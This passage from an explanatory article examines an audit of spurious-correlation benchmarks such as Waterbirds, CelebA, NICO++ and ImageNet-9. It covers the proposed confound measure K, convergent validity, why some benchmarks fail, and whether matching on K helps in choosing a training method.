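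The published values lie between −0.47 and 2.39, so they are presumably averages per image. If so, the Waterbirds value of 1.32 would correspond to a standard model that typically gives the right label a probability of 0.20 and a reweighted model that gives it 0.75, since the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.20 is 1.32.

### Checking that K responds to the confound

To see whether K behaves as intended, Bell and colleagues altered existing datasets and recalculated it.

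| Change | Effect on K |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlation between class and confound, on Waterbirds and CelebA | Rises |
| Noise over the backgrounds of Waterbirds | Falls |
| Plain grey backgrounds | Falls about as much as with full noise |
| Noise over the birds | Rises |
| Random errors in the background labels | K detects the confound less well |

Noise over the backgrounds made no such difference when the backgrounds were uncorrelated with the birds. Mutual information depends only on the labels, so most of these changes don't affect it.

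The two new benchmarks test the same point. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds of Waterbirds with towns and countryside. Animals vs. Plants is the dataset from Asia and Europe in which the confound, the continent, is too hard to recognize from the images. Both have as many images in each group as Waterbirds, so I(Y;A) is 0.54 bits for all three. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and Citybirds but only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants.

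K was also stable when the researchers changed how they trained the models. Values calculated with group DRO instead of reweighting correlated at 0.97 with the originals, and other learning rates and batch sizes gave correlations above 0.9.

### Which benchmarks passed

Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against their difference in K. Convergent validity is how steeply agreement falls as that difference grows. A value of 0.41 means that the correlation between two benchmarks' scores drops by 0.41 for each one-point increase in their difference in K.

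| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
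| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNet-9 fails all three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but fail the last. NICO++ has a K of −0.47 and a spread of 11.14 across groups, and Bell and colleagues keep it among the valid benchmarks.

Animals vs. Plants is the most informative failure. Its designers made sure the confound was useless, yet accuracy still differed between groups and between methods, so a gap between groups doesn't prove that a confound caused it. The paper sets no numerical cutoffs, and the differences between benchmarks that pass and those that fail are sometimes narrow. For example, Animals vs. Plants and MetaShift have almost the same spread across methods, and only their convergent validity separates them.

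The verdict on MultiNLI, where the confound is the presence of negation words, is less secure. Bell and colleagues calculate K with BERT for text and a ResNet-50 for images, and they warn that the text and image values are not comparable. But MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks in the audit, and one comparison isn't enough to calculate a slope, so the figure for MultiNLI must depend on image benchmarks. They add that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI as a test of spurious correlations, which it was not designed to be, and not the dataset itself.

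### Why ImageNet-9 fails

ImageNet-9 fails because of how SubpopBench uses it. The dataset has no background labels, so the methods use the nine class labels instead. The 183,006 training images would divide exactly into nine classes of 20,334. If the classes are equal in size, every image gets a weight of 9, which multiplies the whole loss by a constant and leaves training essentially unchanged. The reweighted model is then the same as the standard one, so K has to be about zero.

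The 2023 scores support this explanation. Standard training and three reweighting methods all had a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% on ImageNet-9 and 27.7% on Living17, the two datasets without such labels.

So K would be near zero here even if the networks relied only on backgrounds. The swap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which needs no labels, shows that they do use backgrounds. The audit is a good reason not to rank methods on the SubpopBench version of ImageNet-9, but it does not invalidate the swap.

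The spread of 0.65 points across groups is also oddly small. With 450 test images per class and an accuracy near 77%, chance alone would spread the scores of nine classes by about 2 points. Bell and colleagues may have calculated the 0.65 figure over a different grouping of the images.

### How far the method rankings disagree

The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++ could have causes other than an invalid benchmark. *Change is Hard* doesn't class NICO++ as a spurious-correlation dataset. The main difficulties in NICO++ are rare classes, rare contexts, and combinations of class and context that are missing from the training data. A method that rebalances groups can't help a group with no training examples, so success on Waterbirds may not carry over.

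The NICO++ scores may also be very noisy. The benchmark's 60 classes and six contexts make 360 possible groups, with about 49 test images each on average and far fewer in some. In Bell and colleagues' runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which match 15, 16 and 17 right answers out of 45. Each score averages three runs, so the worst group may have only 15 images. The best method would then have beaten group DRO by two answers out of 45.

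The reversal also depends on the setting. Bell and colleagues used scores from experiments in which the methods had access to group labels. In the main results of *Change is Hard*, where the methods had no group labels, DFR was best on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. Across the 17 methods there, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.39, but it drops to −0.12 when DFR is excluded. So a method's rank on one of these benchmarks does little to predict its rank on the other, but the evidence for a systematic reversal is weak.

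### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners calculate K for their own data and pick the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, including Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. They compared it with picking the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or the one with the best average over the valid ones (resampling, which draws equally from all groups).

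| Dataset | Best over all | Best over valid | Best on closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |

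The closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting the tie on NICO++. It gained at most 1.1 points over the better alternative, and on MetaShift it scored 7.7 points below resampling. On average, the closest benchmark gave 71.8%, the valid benchmarks 72.3%, and all benchmarks 71.5%. These results support leaving out invalid benchmarks slightly more than they support matching on K.

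Even the closest benchmark sometimes has a quite different K. MetaShift had a K of 0.18, and its closest benchmark was Coloured MNIST at 0.80, with NICO++ almost as near at −0.47. The closest benchmark to CelebA was CheXpert, whose K differed by more than 1. With so few benchmarks, a practitioner may find none that resembles their data.

### What K and agreement can't establish

Computing K requires a group label for every image, so K can't be used to assess a confound that the designers never annotated. For the kettles, reweighting by kitchen and garden would give a value for K even if nobody had noticed the camping kettles. But reweighting also gives the rare camping kettles more weight, since most of them are in gardens. Some of the improvement attributed to the background would therefore come from better recognition of camping kettles. Unlike K, the swap can separate these two effects.

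K depends on both the benchmark and the model. If a newer network recognizes the birds so well that the background no longer helps, K falls even though the images are the same. Anyone testing another architecture therefore has to recalculate K instead of using the published values.

Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence of validity when they share materials. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity in the audit, but they contain the same kinds of cut-out birds, come from the same script, and have the same group sizes. Their agreement with each other raises both of their convergent validity scores. If both contain the mislabelled land birds, both could favour the same method for the same bad reason.

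Researchers also interpret high agreement between benchmarks in different ways. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two general tests for language models, and treats it as a sign that the second adds little to the first. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compares how mathematics tests rank language models, and attributes the lower agreement of AIME 2024, a competition exam, to its unusual difficulty. Neither a high nor a low correlation shows by itself whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended.

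Two sound benchmarks can also disagree because their designers mean different things by "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers call a correlation spurious for four reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to hold in new data, a person would not use it, or using it does harm. For example, scanners might leave a mark on images that reliably predicts disease at every hospital where the model will be used. A benchmark designed to test relevance would penalize a model for using the mark, while one designed to test generalization would reward it.
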